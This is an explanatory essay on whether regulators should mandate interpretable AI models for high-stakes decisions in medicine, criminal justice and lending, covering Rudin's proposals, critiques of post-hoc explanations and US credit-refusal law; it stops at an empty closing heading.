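# Should regulators require AI systems in high-stakes uses to be transparent by construction?

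## What would a law requiring transparent AI actually require?

Banks, hospitals and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need monitoring and who is released on bail. A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a score or a label. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a computer finds the formula by fitting it to past cases. The formula may have five terms or many millions. With the largest formulas, nobody can trace how the facts about a person led to that person's score.

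Some researchers want the law to keep models that are not transparent by construction out of decisions that put people's liberty, home or health at risk. They propose an architecture mandate, a legal rule about how developers build a model rather than how well it performs or what its owner says about it. An architecture mandate is a design standard, which prescribes how to make a thing. A performance standard prescribes the result and leaves the method to the maker. For example, a building code sets a design standard if it requires a brick wall of a given thickness between two flats, and a performance standard if it requires a wall that can hold back fire for an hour.

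### Too complicated, or secret

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for a mandate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" both for a formula too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. The usual example of a complicated formula is a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. The usual example of a secret formula is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again after release. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could follow the formula if the company published it. Companies that want to keep a formula secret also have a reason to make it complicated, because rivals could easily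 reverse-engineer a short one.

A law requiring transparent AI has to settle both what form a model may take and who gets to see it. Publishing the code can be useful even if the model is hard to understand. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, recount how a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of a program for analysing mixtures of DNA. Doubts about its accuracy came to light, and the program went out of use. But if a bank published every number in a large neural network, a refused applicant still wouldn't know the reason for the decision. She wouldn't know it either if the model were a five-line formula that the vendor kept secret.

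A model is transparent by construction, or interpretable, when its developer has restricted its form so that a person can follow how it computes each output without a second model to explain it. Garrett and Rudin call such a model a "glass box". Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) describes it to lawyers as a system that shows the factors and weights behind its predictions.

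The restriction enters while the computer is looking for the formula. Ordinary training looks for the formula with the smallest error on past cases. To get an interpretable one, the developer adds a charge for size, so that the computer minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of terms in the model.

If the developer sets λ, the penalty for each term, at 0.01, adding a term is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Size is not always the right thing to penalize. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a short model suits a table of medical or credit records, but an image classifier that looked at only a few pixels would not help anyone understand it. They doubt that any single definition of interpretability could work for every field. A legislature would therefore have to write a definition for each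 use or leave that to a regulator.

A post-hoc explanation leaves a black-box model unchanged and uses a separate method to explain its output. SHAP and LIME, two widely used tools, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but an unfaithful one can still look accurate. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record and never uses race. Because age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, but that rule would be a false explanation of how the first model works.

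Rudin and colleagues compare three estate agents pricing a house. The first gives only a price. The second adds that the roof and back yard determined it, which is about as much explanation as many post-hoc methods provide. The third, the interpretable one, shows comparable houses and explains how their roofs and yards led to the price.

### A complete model

Doctors use the 2HELPS2B score to estimate the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure. Many of these seizures have no outward sign, so hospitals look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built the score from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. Rudin was one of the team. Their algorithm could assign only whole-number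 points, and to no more than six factors. This is the entire model:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic-type spikes | 1 |
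| An earlier seizure | 1 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A woman in intensive care has become confused after a head injury. Her notes mention a seizure two years ago (1 point). The EEG shows discharges that repeat on the left side of her brain (1 point), and they come 2.5 times a second (1 point). The doctor finds none of the other signs, so her total is 3 and her risk of seizure is 50%. If a nurse then discovers that the old seizure belongs in another patient's notes, the total drops to 2 and the risk to 27%. If the old seizure was hers and the next hour of recording shows a brief burst of rhythmic discharges, her total rises to 5 and her risk to 88%. Anyone on the ward can redo the sum and see which fact changed it. They still need training to recognise the patterns on the EEG,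 and nothing in the table explains why those patterns are associated with seizures.

The score's predictions have held up in new patients. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 2,111 patients at six centres. Seizures occurred in 34% of patients with 2 points (27% predicted) and 55% of those with 3 points (50% predicted). The paper recommends at least 24 hours of monitoring for patients with 2 points or more, 12 hours for those with 1 point, and one hour for those with none. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on 670 shorter recordings in Taiwan. Seizure rates rose from 12% at 1 point to 100% at 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high.

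Points systems are one of several kinds of interpretable model. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the computer tries in order. Rudin's three-rule example predicts re-arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In a decision tree, the answer to each question leads to another question or to a prediction. An additive model has a separate curve for each variable, such as one showing how risk changes with age, and adds up the values from all the curves. A prototype network, a type of neural network for images, compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training data (this bird's throat with that sparrow's throat, for example) and adds up the similarity scores.

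Points systems, rule lists, trees and additive models suit tabular data, which comes in rows and named columns, like a credit file. Prototype networks are for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. They are less transparent than the seizure score. A person can see which parts the network compared and how much each comparison counted, but the network learned its own measure of similarity.

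### Five possible rules for one loan model

Suppose a bank decides on mortgages with a model that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees. A person could read any one tree but couldn't follow how they all combine. The bank could instead use a short set of rules. Rudin sketches one that refuses a loan to anyone who has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or has at least four bad past accounts, or has a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts. A refused applicant would need to see only the clause that applied to her to understand the decision.

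A legislature that dislikes the several hundred trees could choose among five rules. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Rule | What the bank must do | What the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell applicants that it uses a model | Using the model without saying so |
| Explanation duty | Give refused applicants reasons, whatever kind of model it uses | Refusing without reasons |
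| Comparison duty | Report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task | Deploying the trees without having tried anything simpler |
| Conditional mandate | Use an interpretable model if an equally accurate one exists | The trees, if the short rules match them |
| Outright mandate | Use an interpretable model | The trees, however accurate |

A requirement to disclose the use of AI would change the least. Brookings' *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, a statement to the US Senate, stresses that people should be able to understand when and how AI affects their creditworthiness or a mortgage approval. Disclosure alone would tell them when AI was involved but very little about how it affected the decision.

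According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's central bank already requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for refusing a loan. Our bank could meet such a rule without changing its model. It could run SHAP on each refusal and list the largest contributions in the letter. The wording of the law would determine whether that explanation has to be faithful to the model. Rudin complains that the European Union's data protection law leaves this unclear.

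The comparison duty goes further because it requires the bank to build a second model, though the bank may then ignore that model. Only the conditional and outright mandates control which model the bank uses, so only they are architecture mandates.

### What Rudin proposed

Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* contains two of these five rules. One is the conditional mandate. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an interpretable model with "the same level of performance" exists. Selling a black box despite such an alternative might then count as false advertising. Rudin expects the rule to exclude commercial models for predicting re-arrest and possibly some for credit scoring, and proposes paying the developers of interpretable replacements a lump sum instead of licence fees. She also warns that too broad a rule could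 drive companies away from useful work.

Her other proposal, which she called weaker, is the comparison duty. Organisations that introduce black boxes would be "mandated to report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods". She thought this might have much the same effect, because organisations would have to try such methods and outsiders could judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the opacity.

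How much the two proposals differ in practice depends on what "same" means. Suppose the bank's trees score 0.80 for accuracy and the short rules score 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The bank could meet a comparison duty by publishing both scores, and then keep using the trees. Under a conditional mandate, someone would have to decide whether 0.79 counts as the same as 0.80, and Rudin's paper doesn't specify a margin.

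The seizure score poses the same problem with real figures. It reached 0.819 on this scale. When Struck and colleagues dropped the limit on size and the requirement to use whole numbers, they got a formula with 21 variables that scored 0.837. The margins of error overlap, and the team preferred the model that a doctor can work out by hand. That was surely sensible at the bedside, but a vendor's lawyer would argue that the 21-variable formula is more accurate. A workable statute would need to name a measure of accuracy and say how large a difference is acceptable.

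Rudin later put a revised rule to the US Senate, which held a forum on AI transparency, explainability and copyright on 29 November 2023 (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). In a written statement, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin urged regulators to aim for "NO black box models for high stakes decisions that deeply affect someone's life", unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. This wording is stricter than the earlier one in one respect, because to defend its trees the bank would have to show that nobody could build such a model, not just that none exists yet.

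Unlike the 2019 proposal, the Senate version covers only tabular data with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, on the ground that complex models are no more accurate there. The statement also defines high-stakes decisions to include, at a minimum, decisions about freedom (bail and parole), loan decisions that determine whether someone can buy a home, and many healthcare decisions.

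Rudin allows exceptions where the model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result. Rudin and colleagues give the example of software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, which a doctor can correct by eye. These exceptions would apply to very few of the systems the rule covers, because no model predicts an uncertain outcome perfectly and no loan officer can check today whether an applicant will default in three years. They would matter if a legislature extended the rule to images.

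Garrett and Rudin want a broader rule for criminal cases, a presumption in favour of glass-box AI that the government could overcome only with strong evidence. They apply it to face recognition and DNA analysis as well as risk scores, so it covers more than tabular data.

Proposals of this kind are still being made. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts a "White-Box Mandate" by 2031, in which regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration move toward guidance favouring interpretable designs over post-hoc explanation where AI makes high-stakes decisions on its own. Despite the name, such guidance would be weaker than either mandate in the table, because developers could lawfully depart from it.

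## What reasons are given for a mandate, and do they hold?

Supporters of a mandate make four main arguments. Post-hoc explanations can misrepresent how a model reached its decision. Institutions owe people reasons they can contest. Companies earn more from secret models than from simple ones, so they build too few simple ones. Mistakes are easier to find in a model that someone can read. All four arguments have some merit, but several would also justify a weaker rule, such as mandatory disclosure or testing.

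### Explanations that don't match the model

Rudin argues that an explanation matching the black box for every applicant would itself be a complete model, so the bank could use it instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong about at least one applicant. If the two agree for 90% of applicants, one in ten gets a false explanation and can't tell from the letter that it is false.

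Explanations can also give too little information to be useful. Image classifiers often come with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look essentially the same. Garrett and Rudin add that explanations tend to go wrong when a person's score is near the cut-off, which is when that person has the most reason to dispute the result.

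Rudin's argument applies to explanations meant to imitate the whole model. It doesn't rule out true statements about a single decision. A bank might write to a rejected applicant, "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It may be exactly right, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt figure and running the model again. But many different counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision.

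In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used an ordinary black-box model and found more than 100 explanations for each person in a standard set of German credit records. They also applied four explanation methods to a single prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 inputs, while another method gave the most to the ninth. On a set of breast cancer records, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

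Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Suppose a lender refuses a woman who earns $25,000 and owes $12,000, and would have accepted her if she had earned $5,000 more or owed $3,000 less. The lender can truthfully tell her either that her income was too low or that her debts were too high, and it can choose which reason to send. If it used short rules like those in the mortgage example, it could print the whole clause, and she would see both ways she could have been accepted.

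The choice of explanation matters because the lender has an interest in it. When a software company helps doctors look for skin cancer, the company and the doctors both want the most useful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it, and it can find one without lying. Other researchers have shown that developers can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

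*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctor and machine more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Bordt and colleagues could accept most of this, because they think post-hoc explanations are useful where everyone shares a goal, and that medical diagnosis is such a case to a degree. The reply doesn't extend to loans or bail, where the parties' goals can conflict.

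Bordt and colleagues themselves offer a more damaging reply. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run cases through the model and see the results. But an examiner with that access can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation. So the weakness of explanations is a reason to stop relying on them, which a legislature could do either by ordering tests or by banning black boxes. Bordt and colleagues see a ban as the only answer for a legislature that won't allow the deployer any discretion, and they warn that a ban may hold back innovation.

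They also expect interpretable models to be harder to abuse, but they knew of no research on what happens when the party using such a model has something to hide. For example, a bank might find several equally accurate sets of rules and publish the one that looks best.

Testing can miss errors in individual cases, though. A regulator who runs thousands of cases can learn whether a bank's model treats women worse than men, but the results won't show a refused applicant that the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment against her.

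### Reasons a person can contest

For criminal trials, Garrett and Rudin base their case on rights that American defendants already have. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence. Defendants may confront the witnesses against them. A party that calls an expert must show that the expert used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the facts. Garrett and Rudin argue that these rights mean little if nobody can say how a program reached its result. A lawyer can ask a witness which facts led to a conclusion, but a witness who is passing on a black box's score cannot answer.

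Who carries the burden of proof matters in practice because most defendants are poor, many can't pay for an expert, and many plead guilty before anyone has examined the evidence. In 2022 New York's highest court upheld the use of secret DNA software and left it to the defence to show a "particularized" need to examine it. Garrett and Rudin's presumption in favour of interpretable "glass box" systems would reverse this, requiring the government to show something like a compelling state interest, a demanding constitutional standard. They think the government might succeed on national security grounds if independent researchers vet the system. They also allow that a future black box might perform so much better than any interpretable model that a court should accept it with explanations.

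In March 2026 Garrett made the same argument about government decisions in general, including those on health benefits. The US Constitution's Due Process Clause entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes their liberty or property, and Garrett told Duke Law, "A black box system offers no notice." He cited Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after face recognition software matched him to surveillance footage. A court ordered prosecutors to disclose the software's design, specifications and operation. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial, fighting for that information.

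Arteaga's case is a strong argument for disclosure but a weaker one for an architecture mandate, because the court ordered prosecutors to describe the software and didn't require a different kind. The same is true of a breathalyser case in which New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the manufacturer to release its source code, and outside reviewers then found significant errors in it. Still, even with a full description of a face recognition network, Arteaga wouldn't know why it selected his face.

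Garrett also says that governments must choose between interpretable, well-tested AI and black boxes of uncertain reliability. That leaves out well-tested black boxes and untested interpretable models. A defendant needs to know how a program reached its result and how often it is wrong, and a readable formula shows only the first.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a broader case in *The Right to Explanation*. One of her examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to score its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh says they lacked "informed self-advocacy", the ability to argue for one's interests to the people in charge and to act on knowledge of the rules. A teacher who knows the rules can work towards a better score and challenge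 one that is based on a mistake.

Vredenburgh holds that an interest becomes a right if it is weighty, widely shared and under threat, if nothing else would protect it equally well, and if protecting it imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks the interest in explanation meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones when they control something as important as credit or work.

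The right she defends doesn't obviously require an interpretable model. She wants institutions to explain their rules and the main causes of outcomes across the population, with free experts to help people understand them. A school district could publish the aims of its scoring system and show which factors usually raise or lower a score, even if the model were a black box. So her argument supports a duty to explain, but it supports a mandate only if no account of a black box is good enough for a teacher to act on. The argument for that claim has to come from Rudin or from Bordt and colleagues.

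In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Legislatures don't need to settle that dispute. They create many legal rights because those rights are useful, and could create this one if it caught enough mistakes to justify the expense.

### Aspirin, judges and double standards

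Some medical ethicists think that people who demand reasons from AI systems misunderstand medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on both because there is evidence that they work. Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a patient needs proof that a model works, and patients may die unnecessarily if a hospital accepts a less accurate model because it is readable.

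That is a good answer to anyone who wants a model to explain disease, which an interpretable model doesn't do either. But an interpretable model can help staff catch mistakes. With the seizure score, a nurse can see that an old seizure from another patient's notes has added a point, just as a nurse can notice a double dose of aspirin without understanding how the drug works. With a black box, a wrong entry in the notes can change the result without leaving any trace that the staff could recognise.

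The comparison with drugs also assumes good evidence. A trial can show that a drug helps patients on average, and a model that has been through an equally careful trial deserves similar trust, but one that has only matched old records does not. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. That seems about right, because a doctor can order another test before acting on a model's output, and the patient loses that protection when the machine acts alone.

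A related complaint is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, who are allowed to make high-stakes decisions without being able to explain how they reached them. An experienced doctor may not be able to say why a patient looks ill. A judge may reach a decision first and find the reasons afterwards, which is very much what critics dislike about SHAP.

Vredenburgh has a consistent answer, since the right she defends applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque software. Bordt and colleagues suggest two further differences between human experts and AI systems. People learn to trust an expert whose explanations keep proving correct, and an expert who expects to be asked again has a reason to be truthful. An applicant who receives a single letter from a bank has no such history to rely on. A hidden bias in a university's software could also affect tens of thousands of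 applications, far more than one prejudiced admissions officer would read.

A model has no claim to equal treatment. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, applicants lose nothing when the law holds software to a higher standard than loan officers. The objection to this double standard becomes serious if a strict rule leads a court to replace a useful black box with worse unaided judgement, which would harm defendants. Garrett and Rudin agree that human decisions in criminal justice are biased and fallible, so they can't treat a return to them as a safe default.

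### Profit from secrecy

One argument for a mandate is that the market will supply too few simple models, however good they are, because they are hard to sell. A company can license a secret formula to many courts, but it can't easily charge for three short rules. Rudin says that companies paid per prediction could see their profits "obliterated" if customers switched to interpretable models. She also sees no obvious business in selling a rule list like her own, even though it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

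At least one court has treated the vendor's business model as a reason for secrecy. A Pennsylvania defendant asked for independent scientists to review the DNA software used in his case. The appeals court refused, saying that "it would not be possible to market" the program "if it were available for free". Garrett and Rudin answer that government shouldn't protect such profits without a substantial showing that the product beats the interpretable alternatives. They add that a vendor can disclose its methods to the court under seal.

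Rudin thinks the incentives also make vendors careless, because a company still gets its fee if a typing error in a risk score keeps a man in prison for an extra two years. She compares this to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She also cites BreezoMeter, whose proprietary air quality model Google used during California's 2018 wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were reporting ash on their cars. This is a good example of misplaced trust in a secret model, but no outsider knows why the model failed, so we can't conclude that a readable one would have done better.

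The argument is partly about secrecy rather than complexity. If COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, a disclosure rule would solve the problem without changing the model's form. When the state is the customer, it could also require publication in the contract, or fund models and release them for free. Free tools already exist without a mandate. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial, scores nine factors on a short worksheet, and researchers have released open-source software for analysing DNA mixtures.

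A bank that builds a lending model for its own use isn't selling predictions, so it has less to gain from making the formula complicated. It may still want secrecy to stop applicants from gaming the score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score can't be gamed in a harmful way, because whatever raises it should also make someone a better borrower. That is true of paying off debts, but it wouldn't be true if the model had found that people who apply in the morning repay more often, since anyone could apply in the morning without becoming a better borrower.

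Simple models face obstacles besides secrecy. Rudin says that universities now train researchers in deep learning and seldom in interpretable methods, that standard software offers little support for these methods, and that many organisations have nobody who can build an interpretable model. A mandate would increase demand for those skills, but so would grants and public contracts. The market failure is plausible, though Rudin supports it with examples and doesn't measure it. It most directly justifies public money for simple models, and a ban on opaque models would need further argument.

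### Finding the mistakes

Some errors come from the people who fill in a model's input form. Rudin assumes that a clerk makes a mistake in 1% of entries. The chance of at least one mistake is then 73% on a form with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 5% on a form with five. With a shorter form, the clerk has fewer chances to make a mistake and the defendant has fewer entries to check.

Other errors lie in the data. Rudin once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could read a model, see that something in the records made no sense, and correct it.

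Rudin's medical example supports her case less well. A neural network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment, not the patient. Rudin says an interpretable model would have exposed this, but so would "even an explainable model." If that is correct, the hospital needed some way to inspect the model, and a post-hoc method would have been enough.

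In all these cases, specialists were looking for faults. Garrett and Rudin think interpretable models will also help lawyers and judges detect errors in individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Half could see how the model arrived at the price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The rest saw only the price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

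People who could see how the two-input model worked understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than any other group. But they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary flats than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though doing so would have improved their estimates.

The team then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The team changed the set-up three times to find out why.

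| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of showing the workings on the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US norm | People corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the odd layout | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

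Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures on the screen distracted people from the flat itself. That fits the third and fourth experiments, where the harm disappeared when people had already studied the flat or when a message told them to look at it. In the first two experiments, people did worst when they could see the workings of the eight-input model. The team noticed that pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence, but it is a problem for any law that treats a long readable formula as better than none.

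Evidence from one linear formula for the price of flats is limited. The participants were members of the public paid a fixed fee, while a judge or doctor has more training and more at stake. The three-bathroom flat was also invented, so it had no true price. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula departed from the model's prediction about as much as those who didn't, though their final estimates were worse. Still, a mandate that relied on borrowers or defendants to spot errors themselves would most need to help people like these participants, and showing them the formula didn't help.

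Transparency did help the researchers, who could read the $350,000 in the formula and so knew that the model would overprice a small flat with three bathrooms. They say such a flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. The fourth argument therefore holds for developers, inspectors and defence experts who have time to look for faults. For a loan officer with a queue of applications, the experiments suggest other safeguards. The software could flag unusual cases, and the officer could write down her own estimate before she sees the model's.

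## Did the duty to explain credit refusals keep opaque models out of lending?

American lenders have had to give refused applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s. Credit therefore shows how a duty to explain decisions affects the models companies build when no rule governs the models' design. The duty has not kept opaque models out of lending. Some lenders now use models with hundreds of inputs and run a separate tool to find the reasons for each refusal. The duty probably made some of those models simpler, but other rules and ordinary business caution also contributed.

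### What a refused applicant is owed

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating against women, and broadened it in 1976. Under Section 1691 of the U.S. Code, a lender must either send its reasons with every refusal or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The statement must give the "specific reasons" for the refusal. According to a Senate report quoted by a federal appeals court in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), some refusals rest on wrong information, and a statement of reasons gives the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake".

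Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires the lender to give its principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or of its internal standards.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under it, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must list a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as "age of automobile", but need not explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" even when "too short a period of residence" would be more useful. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help.

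The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit. Disclosing these factors doesn't discharge the lender's duty to give the principal reasons for its own decision, because the factors explain only the score, which often comes from an outside company such as FICO. The Act's notice rules also apply to employers, landlords and insurers who act on credit reports (CFPB, 2024).

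### Two correct letters from one scorecard

Lenders usually give their reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "length of employment". With a traditional scorecard, a points system like the seizure score, finding the codes takes only subtraction. Under the commentary, the lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants.

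Suppose a bank requires 200 points for a credit card and scores four factors. A woman applies and gets 155.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 66 | 6 | 92 | 32 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 56 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 53 | 13 | 54 | 14 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 33 | 8 | 33 | 8 |
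| Total | 155 | 202 | 47 | 235 | 80 |

If the bank lists two reasons and compares the applicant with people who barely passed, her letter will cite card use and length of credit history. If it compares her with everyone, the letter will cite payment record and card use, because her payment record is poor by general standards but almost as good as that of people who barely passed. Both letters are accurate, and the bank may send either. So a model that is transparent by construction still leaves the lender some choice about what to tell her, although anyone with the table of points could check both letters.

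### The same applicant and a boosted-tree model

Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with boosted trees, a model of several hundred decision trees like the one in the mortgage example. The computer fits each new tree to the errors of those before it. The commentary's two methods compare points factor by factor, but this model gives no factor a fixed number of points, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. For example, a recent missed payment may be a much weaker warning on a card that the customer rarely uses than on one in frequent use, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research group FinRegLab drew up with large banks.

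Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 10%. A typical approved applicant has a risk of 3%, and our applicant has 19%. Her short credit history adds 6 percentage points and her recent applications add 1. Her missed payment alone would add 1 point and her heavy card use alone would add 2, but together they add 9. The bank has to decide how to divide those 9 points between the two.

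One method resets a single factor to its typical value and measures how far the risk falls. Her risk drops by 7 points without the missed payment and by 8 without the heavy card use. Both drops include the 6 points that arise only when the two factors occur together. SHAP instead splits those 6 points equally between the factors, so the missed payment gets 4 points in total and card use gets 5.

The bank must also choose whom to compare her with. Suppose it picks someone who barely qualified, with a risk of 9%, and who differs from the typical approved applicant only in having a credit history as short as hers. Her short history then accounts for none of the difference between her risk and that person's.

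| Factor | Reset one factor at a time | SHAP, against a typical approved applicant | SHAP, against someone who just qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Recent applications | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When SHAP compares her with a typical approved applicant, it ranks her short history first, while the other two columns rank it third and last. With the scorecard, the bank could choose only the comparison group, and both methods would then have given the same gaps. With the trees, it also chooses how to divide the joint effects. As Bordt and colleagues described, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, but here the law requires the lender to name one.

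The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official method. Since the official methods can produce different results, that condition gives lenders a wide choice of methods.

### What the regulator said about black boxes

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give the specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Rohit Chopra, the agency's director at the time, said that the applicant's right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm" (quoted in a Federalist Society opinion piece).

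A lender that can't find the reasons for a model's refusals can't lawfully use that model to refuse credit. This comes close to restricting which model architectures lenders can use, but post-hoc explanations offer a way to keep using opaque ones. The circular acknowledged such methods in a footnote, which told lenders to check that they were accurate but didn't specify how.

A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders who tick the nearest phrase on the CFPB's sample form when the true reason isn't there. If a model refused someone because of his profession, the CFPB said, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal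 Trade Commission had already accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing credit lines partly because customers had used pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. They had stated clearly that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from explaining a refusal, but they only set out how the agency read the law and never imposed legal requirements. The statute still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to match the factors the lender actually scored, so the withdrawal did not make complexity a valid excuse.

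In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, describes three changes:

- The CFPB removed the "effects test". Under that test a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on one race or sex, unless the practice met a business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.
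- It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to spoken or written statements and images, which leaves out decisions such as where to open branches.
- It barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, and tightened the other conditions for running them.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, opposes all three, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the rule on refusal notices among the parts the CFPB left unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the amendments. Ending the effects test may still affect how lenders build models, because it removes one reason to find out which factors drive their refusals. Lenders in some states still have that reason under state law, and mortgage lenders have it under the Fair Housing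 Act.

### Can the tools find the real reasons?

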